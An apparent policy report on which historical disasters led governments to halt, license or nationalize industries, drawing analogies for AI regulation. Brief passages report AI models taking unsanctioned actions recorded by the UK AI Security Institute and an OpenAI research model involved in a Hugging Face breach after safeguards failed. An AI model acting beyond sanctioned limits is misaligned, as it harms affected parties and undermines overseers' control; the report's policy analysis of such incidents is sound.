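Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a long-established airliner. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered software that automatically pushed the nose down.

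The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the aircraft. On November 7 it ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, an internal FAA analysis in December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency expected the instructions to keep the risk acceptable until Boeing finished changing the software.

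On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the MAX, but did so on March 13, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that pointed to similarities between the crashes.

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, four and a half months after the first. The order lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training. The second crash killed fewer people than the first, but after it, it was much harder to argue that the first had been an isolated event or that the new instructions were enough. The FAA was also almost alone by then in still allowing the aircraft to fly, which added to the pressure from fear of another crash.

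### Deepwater drilling

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days, and the government estimated that 4.9 million barrels escaped. On May 28, while the well was still leaking, the Interior Department suspended drilling for six months in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 rigs, most of which had no connection to BP's well. Existing wells could keep producing oil.

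Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained why one rig's failure meant all the others posed an immediate danger, and compared its reasoning to treating every aircraft as unsafe after one crash. The department had also damaged its case by presenting its safety report in a way that wrongly suggested outside experts had endorsed the moratorium.

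An appeals court refused to restore the order while the government appealed. On July 12 the department issued a new suspension based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, with a longer explanation of the danger. It lifted this suspension on October 12, seven weeks early, but companies still had to meet new safety rules. The first permit for the kind of well covered by the moratorium came on February 28, 2011, nine months after the original order. The halt therefore lasted about twice as long as the formal suspensions, even though a court had struck down the first one within a month.

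| Case | Harm when officials acted | What they halted | Lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | Six known polio cases | Cutter's vaccine, then all polio vaccine | Two days from the first case for Cutter's, 12 for the rest | About a week before other vaccine began to return |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths | New operating licences | Weeks | About 10 months for low-power testing; first full-power licence 17 months after the accident |
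| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths in two crashes | One aircraft model | Three days from the second crash | 20 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths and a continuing oil spill | New deepwater drilling | 38 days | Four and a half months formally, nine before a comparable new permit |

### The conditions for a halt

In all four cases, officials already had the authority to stop the activity and could say exactly what had to stop. People could manage without it for a time, and officials had reason to fear another accident. These similarities prove little by themselves, because every case ended in a halt. The first MAX crash is a better test. The FAA had the same power over the same aircraft, and airlines had other aircraft to fly, but the agency believed it had the risk under control and did not ground the MAX after 189 deaths.

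Governments' authority over AI is incomplete. The European Commission can order a model off the market, and the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, but neither power clearly extends to training a new model. The drilling case also shows why a sound legal basis matters. The Interior Department could replace its failed order within three weeks because a statute clearly allowed it to suspend dangerous drilling. The Commerce Department might have had more trouble defending its controls if a court had ruled on them.

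A single AI model is easy to identify, and its developer can switch it off if it runs only on the company's servers, but a whole class of models is harder to define. If a government halted every frontier model after an accident with one, the other developers could raise Feldman's objection that their products had done nothing wrong. Evidence of the same fault in several companies' models, like the unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded, would help answer that objection.

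Customers who lose access to one model can switch to a rival, as airlines could fly other aircraft. Withdrawing all frontier models would disrupt the businesses that depend on them much more. But the halts to reactor licensing and deepwater drilling left existing plants and wells in operation, and a government could similarly stop the training of more capable models while leaving current ones on sale. Users would lose little at first, but developers would lose much of the value of their investment, and politicians who fear losing a lead to China would still object.

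An AI accident could raise strong fears of a recurrence, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. But a developer can also change or withdraw all the copies at once, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, and this may reassure officials before they order a halt. OpenAI's two voluntary pauses resembled the FAA's response to the MAX. The September incident did less harm than the breach but led to the wider pause, because the safeguards had failed again. A modest accident after a promised fix may therefore be more likely to bring a halt than a larger one that officials can treat as the first of its kind.

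## What has it taken to bring in licensing elsewhere?

Officials can often order a halt under existing law, but licensing usually requires a new law. In 1938, the United States began reviewing medicines before they could be sold, after one killed about 100 people. It tightened the system in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that had harmed thousands of unborn children, nearly all of them in other countries. Both times, Congress already had a bill that it had been unable to pass.

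### Thalidomide in Europe and the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. It seemed to carry almost no risk of overdose, unlike older sedatives, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). If a woman took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, her child could be born with shortened or missing limbs, or damage to the eyes, ears or heart.

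Vargesson puts the number of children affected by thalidomide at more than 10,000. The historian John Swann gives 8,000 to 10,000 in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview from the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Up to 40% of the babies with severe damage died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

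In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under the law at the time, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Kelsey sent the application back as incomplete because the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and included too little about long-term use.

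Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that some patients taking the drug had developed nerve damage. She asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy, because her wartime research had dealt with drugs that cross the placenta. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in Germany in November 1961, after doctors in two countries had linked it to the birth defects. Merrell passed the news to Kelsey but kept its application open until March 1962. It had given the drug to more than 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and it warned only 37 of them, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The doctors in the trials had given the drug to as many as 20,000 patients, more than 600 of them pregnant. The FDA found 17 affected births in the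 United States. About ten of the mothers had received the drug through Merrell's trials, and the others had taken pills from abroad.

### How a bill about drug prices became a safety law

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. Witnesses described enormous markups. A former drug company executive then surprised the subcommittee by saying that some heavily advertised products did not work.

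Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 to lower drug prices and give the FDA more control over drug research. The industry fought it, with support from the American Medical Association and many medical researchers. Some of his fellow Democrats also opposed it, and the White House did not back it at first.

News of thalidomide made little difference for months. *Time* described the birth defects in February 1962 and printed the drug's American brand name. In April, the *New York Times* reported on page 37 what the heart specialist Helen Taussig had seen in Europe. Kefauver's staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to the *Washington Post*. Mintz's front-page story on July 15, *'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market*, credited Kelsey's "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing the birth of hundreds or thousands of children without arms and legs.

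Other newspapers quickly picked up the story. Within days an Arizona paper reported on a pregnant woman who had taken thalidomide. She was later identified as Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter, and the press followed her attempts to get an abortion. On August 1 President Kennedy told a press conference that the drug showed how urgently consumers needed better protection.

The FDA had drafted provisions to prevent another such disaster, and Kefauver added them to his bill. Most of the bill's measures to increase price competition disappeared, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, both chambers passed the bill unanimously on October 2. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the *Post* article.

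Kennedy had already asked Congress in March to require proof that drugs worked, so a weaker law might have passed without the article. But a unanimous vote for a bill that had faced so much opposition is hard to explain without the public alarm of that summer.

### What the 1962 law added

The FDA could already refuse a drug it did not consider safe, which is how Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market. But before the 1962 law, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days if the agency did nothing, though the government could extend that period to 180 days. The law required the FDA's explicit approval and gave the agency 180 days to grant it or offer a hearing.

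The law also required proof that a drug does what its maker claims. Under the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), that proof had to be "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, so doctors' favourable impressions were no longer enough.

The requirement to prove effectiveness also applied to many older drugs. The FDA had let 9,457 drug applications take effect since 1938, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. Expert panels examined about 16,500 claims for them and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence, according to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw. The panels judged only 434 of the drugs effective for every claimed use.

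Other provisions applied before and after approval. The government could demand reports of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people, and researchers generally had to obtain their patients' consent. Companies had to keep records of harm after a drug went on sale. If a drug became an imminent hazard, the health secretary could suspend its approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

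The efficacy rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The rule came from Kefauver's hearings, and the disaster gave Congress an occasion to pass it, much as the September 11 attacks gave Congress an occasion to pass older criminal-justice proposals in the Patriot Act. The controls on research were more relevant to the American cases, because Merrell's careless trials caused most of the 17 cases of birth defects.

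### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 law

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it for safety. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill in June 1933 to replace the food and drug law of 1906, but the bill did not propose licensing. Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that he and the other drafters kept the existing system, under which officials acted after someone had broken the law. He thought anything more ambitious "would not have been politically practicable".

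Even this milder bill stalled for years. Makers of patent medicines wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize products, apple growers objected to rules on pesticide residues, and two agencies competed to regulate advertising. Deaths and cases of blindness from dinitrophenol, another new drug, had not ended the deadlock.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, but not whether it was toxic.

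Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11, and the association's laboratory soon identified the poison. The FDA sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the medicine. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, but the rest killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, counted at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90. Many of the children had taken the medicine for a sore throat.

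The FDA could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the label was wrong. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

Copeland soon introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had reviewed their safety. The House added a similar provision to the main bill, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on June 25, 1938, eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths. Cavers believed the earlier drafts might not have prevented the disaster. The deaths put licensing into a bill whose drafters had ruled it out, as well as speeding up a law that was already coming.

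### Why 17 births had as much effect as 105 deaths

The elixir killed about six times as many Americans as are known to have been born with defects caused by thalidomide. Both disasters had children among their victims, and both could be blamed on a particular product by the time Congress acted. The elixir's poison was identified within days, but thalidomide had been on sale for years before doctors identified it as the cause. In 1938 the law came eight and a half months after the disaster. In 1962 it came about ten and a half months after thalidomide was withdrawn in Germany, but less than three months after the *Post*'s report.

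In 1962 Americans were reacting mainly to the harm thalidomide might have done in the United States. The European cases showed how many American children the drug would have harmed if Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had approved it, and this made a small domestic toll much more alarming.

Countries with many more victims took longer to introduce licensing. Taussig estimated in 1962 that thalidomide had affected as many as 6,000 babies in Germany, but West Germany did not pass a law requiring proof of safety and efficacy before sale until 1976. Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting side effects, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of another drug. Companies submitted their drugs to the committee voluntarily, and licensing became compulsory only with the Medicines Act of 1968.

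The comparison is the best evidence that the number of victims alone does not determine how soon a country brings in licensing. The United States already had a bill in Congress and an agency that reviewed drugs. Britain and West Germany started with much less in place and built their systems years after the alarm had faded.

### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats killed people for decades before Congress licensed the men who ran them. Their boilers could burst if the iron was weak, the water ran low or the crew let the pressure rise too far. Congress began discussing the problem in 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed about a dozen people. The government later paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate the causes, and its 1836 report included a draft bill.

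In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. In June another explosion, on the *Pulaski* off North Carolina, killed about 100. Congress passed a law in July that required regular inspections of hulls and boilers but gave inspectors no standard for judging whether a boiler was safe. Owners had to employ skilled engineers, but nobody tested their skill.

The explosions continued. In 1848 the commissioner of patents counted 233 since 1816, with 2,563 deaths, and hundreds more people died in 1850 and 1851. Several disasters followed in 1852. The *Saluda* exploded on the Missouri River in April, killing about 100 people, and the *Atlantic* sank in August after a collision on Lake Erie, killing at least 150. Ten days later the president signed a much stronger law, which Congress had been working on before the *Atlantic* sank.

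Under the 1852 law, federal inspectors tested boilers with water under pressure. Engineers and pilots on passenger steamers needed a licence, which the inspectors could take away for incompetence or misconduct. By 1852, explosions had killed roughly 3,000 people over 36 years, in a country with about a fifteenth of today's population.

The weak law may have delayed the stronger one by letting Congress treat the problem as solved. The 14-year delay was also due to resistance from boat owners and to doubts about how far the federal government could interfere with private business. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that disclosure rules for AI, such as California's SB 53, will lead naturally to licensing.

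### The *Titanic* and radio

About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank on April 15, 1912. Four months later Congress required radio operators and stations to have federal licences, although radio had not caused the disaster. The ship's distress call brought the *Carpathia*, which rescued about 700 people.

Radio had also failed in ways that angered the public. The *Californian* was much closer but missed the call because its only operator had gone to bed. False messages that the passengers were safe reached the newspapers, and many people blamed amateur operators. To keep ships from missing calls while an operator slept, Congress passed a separate law requiring a constant radio watch on large passenger ships.

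For years before the *Titanic* sank, the US Navy had complained that amateur radio operators interfered with its signals, and Congress had already considered bills to control them. On April 3, 1912, twelve days before the sinking, the Senate approved an international treaty that required licences for ships' radio stations. The United States would probably have introduced some radio licensing that year without the disaster, so the case is weak evidence of how many deaths it takes to bring in licensing.

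The radio licence was also easier to get than approval for a drug. The government could assign wavelengths and punish misuse, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the commerce secretary could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant. An AI licensing law written this way would let officials track developers but not keep a dangerous model off the market.

### How many deaths, over how long?

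The lags in this table run from the event to the signing of the law.

| Licensing law | Last major event before it | Total harm | What was already waiting | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat engineers and pilots, 1852 | *Saluda* explosion, about 100 dead; other disasters followed | Roughly 3,000 dead from explosions in 36 years | A weak law from 1838 | Under five months from the *Saluda* |
| Radio operators and stations, 1912 | *Titanic*, about 1,500 dead | The same, though radio did not cause the deaths | Earlier bills and a treaty | Four months |
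| New drugs, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, about 105 dead | The elixir deaths, plus an unknown number from other drugs | A bill more than four years old, without licensing | Eight and a half months |
| Stricter drug licensing, 1962 | Thalidomide, 17 affected births in the US | About 10,000 affected children worldwide | A bill more than a year old and an existing regulator | Ten and a half months from the German withdrawal |

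The elixir is the most useful case for estimating what it would take to pass a first licensing law, because the product clearly caused the deaths and Congress had not planned to license drugs. Adjusted for population growth, the 105 deaths in 1937 are equivalent to about 280 in the United States today. This suggests that 100 to 300 deaths within a few weeks could be enough to bring in licensing, if investigators firmly blame one product and a related bill is already well advanced. Without such a bill, even thousands of deaths spread over decades may not force quick action, judging by the steamboats.

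That range could be too high. In 1902 Congress required licences for makers of vaccines and similar products, within a year of contaminated products killing about 22 children in two incidents. People may also tolerate fewer deaths from a new product now than they did in the 1930s. But the range could equally be too low, because all these cases ended in licensing and so leave out disasters of similar size that changed little. No AI incident from 2024 to 2026 tests the range.

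Several AI bills are waiting in Congress, but few besides the Hawley–Blumenthal bill contain anything like licensing. The 1938 law suggests that the others could change quickly after a disaster, since Congress had negotiated that bill for years before adding drug review. A large majority would still have to agree on who should do the reviewing, and the United States has no AI regulator with anything like the experience the FDA had in 1962.

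The kind of accident could also affect what needs a licence. The 1938 law regulated the sale of new drugs but largely left research alone. After Merrell's trials harmed American children, Congress extended control to drugs not yet on the market. A disaster involving an unreleased AI model might likewise lead to rules on testing and internal use, while one involving a public chatbot might lead only to a requirement for approval before release.

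### Licensing without a disaster

The US federal government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926. Crashes were common in the early 1920s, but no single disaster forced Congress to act. Aviation companies asked for regulation because they thought people would not trust flying without it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that governments have historically adapted to new technology only after a catastrophe. Its examples include the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, but federal licensing was already 30 years old by then.

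California similarly passed a law on driverless cars in 2012, years before a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The law told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write permit rules, which the department later used to suspend Cruise. Google, which was developing driverless cars, supported the law because it gave the cars a clear legal status.

Both industries accepted licensing because it helped them build a market. The de facto licensing of frontier models in 2026 also came without deaths, but it arose because officials feared hacking, and the companies had not asked for it. AI developers already have hundreds of millions of customers, so a licence would help them less than it helped the early airlines. They might still support one if it protected them from stricter state laws.

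## What has led governments to take over an industry?

Governments have seldom nationalized an industry to make it safer. In an article on Bunk, a history website, Thomas Hanna lists American takeovers since 1917, including railways and arms makers in the First World War, steel mills during the Korean War, railways again in the 1970s, and failing banks in the 1980s and 2000s. Nearly all came during a war or after a company ran out of money. A few other takeovers on the list of precedents followed accidents or attacks, but the number of deaths does little to explain even those.

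### The atomic monopoly

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and private companies operated its main plants under contract. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by most estimates. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, almost a year later.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Existing owners had to give up ownership in return for "just compensation". The commission also became the exclusive owner of the plants that produced the material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb. This ruled out private power reactors, because reactors produce plutonium as they run. The act also revoked patents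 that were useful only for making fissionable material or weapons. It allowed the death penalty for people who passed on secret data to injure the United States.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gives "the common defense and security" as its paramount objective. Two scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory died of radiation after accidents in 1945 and 1946, but no industrial accident prompted the law. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, and the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant told Congress that only government control could prevent misuse. Few people proposed leaving the bomb to private companies. Atomic Archive describes the bitter argument that followed over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge.

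Officials had begun drafting a bill in July 1945, before the deaths in Japan showed everyone what the weapon could do. The takeover was unusually easy because the government had paid for the plants and already owned nearly everything it was claiming. Congress loosened the monopoly once companies wanted to build power stations, allowing them to own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

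### Airport screening after September 11

Before September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired contractors to do it. The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, and ten weeks later, on November 19, President Bush signed the law creating the Transportation Security Administration (NFTA's *TSA turns 20*). Bush said the law made airport security "a direct Federal responsibility" for the first time (*Remarks on Signing the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, 2001). About 28,000 federal screeners were to replace the contractors within a year, except at five airports that would test alternatives (USINFO's *Bush Signs Aviation Security Bill into Law*, 2001).

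Even after the September 11 attacks, Congress disagreed about whether airport screeners should work for the government. The Senate wanted federal staff. The House passed a bill that would have put federal agents in charge but allowed contractors to do the screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*. The final law let airports apply to return to contractors later.

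The government took over airport screening but left the airlines in private hands. It had already offered them up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees to keep them in business. The 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, had killed 270 people, most of them Americans. Congress tightened the security rules two years later but kept the airlines responsible for screening. The lower death toll is not the only possible explanation for that weaker response, because the bomb had entered the system at a foreign airport, which may have made American screeners seem less at fault.

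### Railtrack and the Hatfield crash

Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway tracks, signals and stations, became a listed company in 1996. On October 17, 2000, a train derailed on a broken rail near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring 70. On October 7, 2001, the High Court put Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, at the government's request. Network Rail, a company without shareholders that the transport department had set up, took over the business in October 2002.

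The Hatfield crash hurt Railtrack mainly by raising its costs. The company urgently reviewed the whole network and claimed it needed an extra £700 million a year to put the track in proper condition, according to Hansard (2001), the record of parliamentary debates. It also had to pay penalties for missing its performance targets. But its costs were already rising because of a project to modernise the West Coast main line. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) gives an initial budget of £2.1 billion for that project and an expected cost of about £8 billion.

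The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding for Railtrack in April 2001. In July the company's chairman told the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, that its position was far worse than he had thought, and that without more help it could not tell investors in November that it was a going concern. Byers refused to write what he called a "blank cheque" and went to court, where the government forecast that Railtrack would have a deficit of £1.7 billion by the following March.

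In October 1999, a deadlier crash killed 31 people at Ladbroke Grove in London, when a driver passed a red signal and two trains collided. The public inquiry criticised Railtrack for failing to act on earlier incidents at the same signal, but the company could still pay its bills and kept the rail network.

Byers had some choice, since subsidies supplied about two-thirds of Railtrack's revenue. His opponent in Parliament, Eric Pickles, said the company was bust "because the Government decided to make it so". Shareholders made a similar argument in *Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another* (2005) and lost. The judge found that a funder does not make a company insolvent by paying only what it owes.

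Railtrack's chief executive, Steve Marshall, called the outcome "renationalisation by the back door", according to Railway Gazette. It added that administration was far worse for shareholders than nationalization with fair compensation. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Railtrack investors accept ‘probable’ unlawful actions* reports that shareholders eventually accepted a deal worth around 250p a share. The directors had wanted 360p. Ministers insisted that Network Rail was a private company, and official statisticians did not move it into the public sector until 2014.

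### The Genoa bridge

On August 14, 2018, a motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed and killed 43 people. Its operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, belonged mainly to Atlantia, which the Benetton family controlled. The Five Star Movement, one of the parties in government, wanted to take away Autostrade's right to run its motorways.

Under the contract, the state would owe the company €23 billion if it revoked the concession early, according to Reorg (2020), a financial news service. In February 2020 the Senate gave final approval to a government decree that cut the sum to between €7 billion and €10 billion, according to Reuters' *Italy's Senate passes new motorway rules in threat to Atlantia's license* (2020). Atlantia denied wrongdoing and promised to fight any revocation in court. Revocation could also have led Autostrade to default on about €10 billion of debt, according to the Reuters journalists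 Landini and Fonte.

At a six-hour cabinet meeting in July 2020, the Five Star Movement demanded the Benettons' immediate removal and a smaller party resisted. Ministers settled for a purchase in which a state-controlled bank, Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, would gradually replace the family (ANSA, 2020). The sale closed on May 5, 2022, almost three years and nine months after the collapse, and Atlantia received €8.2 billion for its 88% stake in Autostrade (Atlantia, 2022). The bank's investment arm held 51% of the buying consortium, and two foreign investment firms, Blackstone and Macquarie, held the rest. Autostrade committed €3.4 billion under a separate settlement (Autostrade per l'Italia, 2022).

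In July 2026 a court convicted Autostrade's former chief executive, Giovanni Castellucci, and 31 others, finding that the bridge's collapse had been "foreseeable and preventable" (Barry and Hendrie, 2026, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*). Castellucci was already serving six years over a 2013 coach crash on another motorway (Xinhua, 2026, *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years*). That crash killed 40 people, only three fewer than the collapse, but Autostrade's owners kept the company. The coach's brakes had failed, so Autostrade was only partly to blame, and the crash did not raise doubts about every other bridge on the network.

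| Takeover | Deaths beforehand | What the state took | Lag | Comparable event without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Over 100,000 in Japan, in war | Fissionable material and the plants producing it | Almost a year from the bombing | None |
| Airport screening, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | Screening of passengers and bags | Ten weeks | Lockerbie bombing, 270 dead |
| Railtrack, 2001–02 | 4 | The national rail network, through a company without shareholders | Under a year to administration, two years to the new owner | Ladbroke Grove crash, 31 dead |
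| Autostrade, 2022 | 43 | A controlling share in the buying consortium | Three years and nine months | 2013 coach crash, 40 dead |

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic because of a dispute over military use of Claude, not because of an accident. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to prioritize orders needed for national defence. The pseudonymous jhallard writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the Pentagon wanted to compel changes to Anthropic's terms of service, though it was unclear how the act could have applied. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk instead.

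President Biden had already used the same act in a milder way. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither use would have transferred ownership, but an order to do particular work for the Pentagon could amount to partial operational control, depending on how much the company could still decide for itself.

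### Public shareholdings

Some of the pressure for public ownership came from OpenAI. According to the American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds*, the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 to give Americans a share in the growth from AI, and it could donate some of its own shares to start it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for some time.

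In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which a sovereign wealth fund would hold for the public. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June to discuss the plan, according to Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI* (2026). That week Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed Sanders's plan but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives, Fortune reported.

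A government can own part of a company without controlling it. According to the newsletter essay *Wind of change*, in August 2025 the US government turned $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% shareholding with no board seats or votes, without needing a new law. A similar holding in OpenAI would give the Treasury a share of the profits, but the company's managers would still decide what to build. Sanders's plan would go much further towards nationalization, but Congress has not passed it. The plan's supporters mainly want to share the wealth from AI, so their success would not depend on an accident.

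### A government-run project and calls for nationalization

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) before China. Congress did not create one. A year later, Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it gives scientists AI tools and computing power through the national laboratories and does not take over any company.

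In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Cheng and Katzke call the comparison with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", partly because the AI industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding. They expect the government to gain influence gradually through several more limited powers, with total nationalization as a last resort. The export controls and pre-release access of 2026 fit their forecast well.

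Others have called for full public ownership. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond Sanders's half share, on the grounds that executives who predict mass job losses can hardly object to losing control. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, which is close to the argument of 1946. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose running the two companies as national laboratories if they fail financially, which is more like the Railtrack case. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes all such forms of control. The main companies were still in private hands when Ackerman's article appeared on October 30.

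### What kind of AI incident could lead to a takeover?

A government would most plausibly take over a frontier developer after an incident that revealed a capability of great military value. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise expects the decision to depend on how governments perceive the risk and on leaps in what AI can do. An AI system that broke into a nuclear command network might be enough, even if it harmed nobody. In 1946 the government already owned the atomic plants, but now it would have to buy or seize companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars and persuade their researchers to stay. A president who seized the companies by decree would risk losing in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

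A terrorist attack using AI could more easily lead the government to take over a particular task, as it took over airport screening after the September 11 attacks. Federal staff might guard the computers that store a model's weights, or test new models in place of the companies' own teams. The airport takeover followed almost 3,000 deaths on American soil, and the Lockerbie bombing suggests that a few hundred might bring only stricter rules.

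An accident could also bankrupt a developer through lawsuits and lost customers. One that kills few people can be enough, as the Hatfield crash was, but Railtrack and Autostrade ran networks that the public needed and could not replace. Most customers of a failed AI company could switch to a rival, and a competitor might buy its models. The state would have a strong reason to step in only if the army, the banks or much of the economy depended on that one company.

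Casualty counts therefore predict nationalization worse than they predict a halt or licensing. Britain took over its rail network after four deaths, but had not done so after 31 deaths a year earlier. Deaths can show that a technology is dangerous, which is a reason to stop it or require approval. They give a government much less reason to own it, unless officials also want it to keep running and no longer trust its owner to run it.

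## How much does the number of deaths matter compared with who sees them?

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine shooting, a schoolboy near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief.

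### Deaths and television coverage

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses these two storms to introduce a larger study of whether news coverage changes what a government does. The study matched 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002 with American evening news broadcasts and US government relief records. The networks covered about 10% of the disasters, and the government sent relief to about 20%.

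Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so a simple comparison would not show that coverage leads to relief. The two economists therefore looked at the Olympic Games and at how much time the networks gave to their top three stories, which rises when big news breaks. Both push disasters off the news but are unrelated to how severe the disasters are. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster in the busiest news period needed about six times as many as one in the quietest.

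News coverage mattered most for disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening. For these, a story raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25 points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief anyway and many small ones never do.

Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many people different kinds of disaster must kill to have the same chance of coverage, if the country, date and number of people affected are the same.

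| Disaster | Share covered by US networks | Deaths needed to match one death in a volcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

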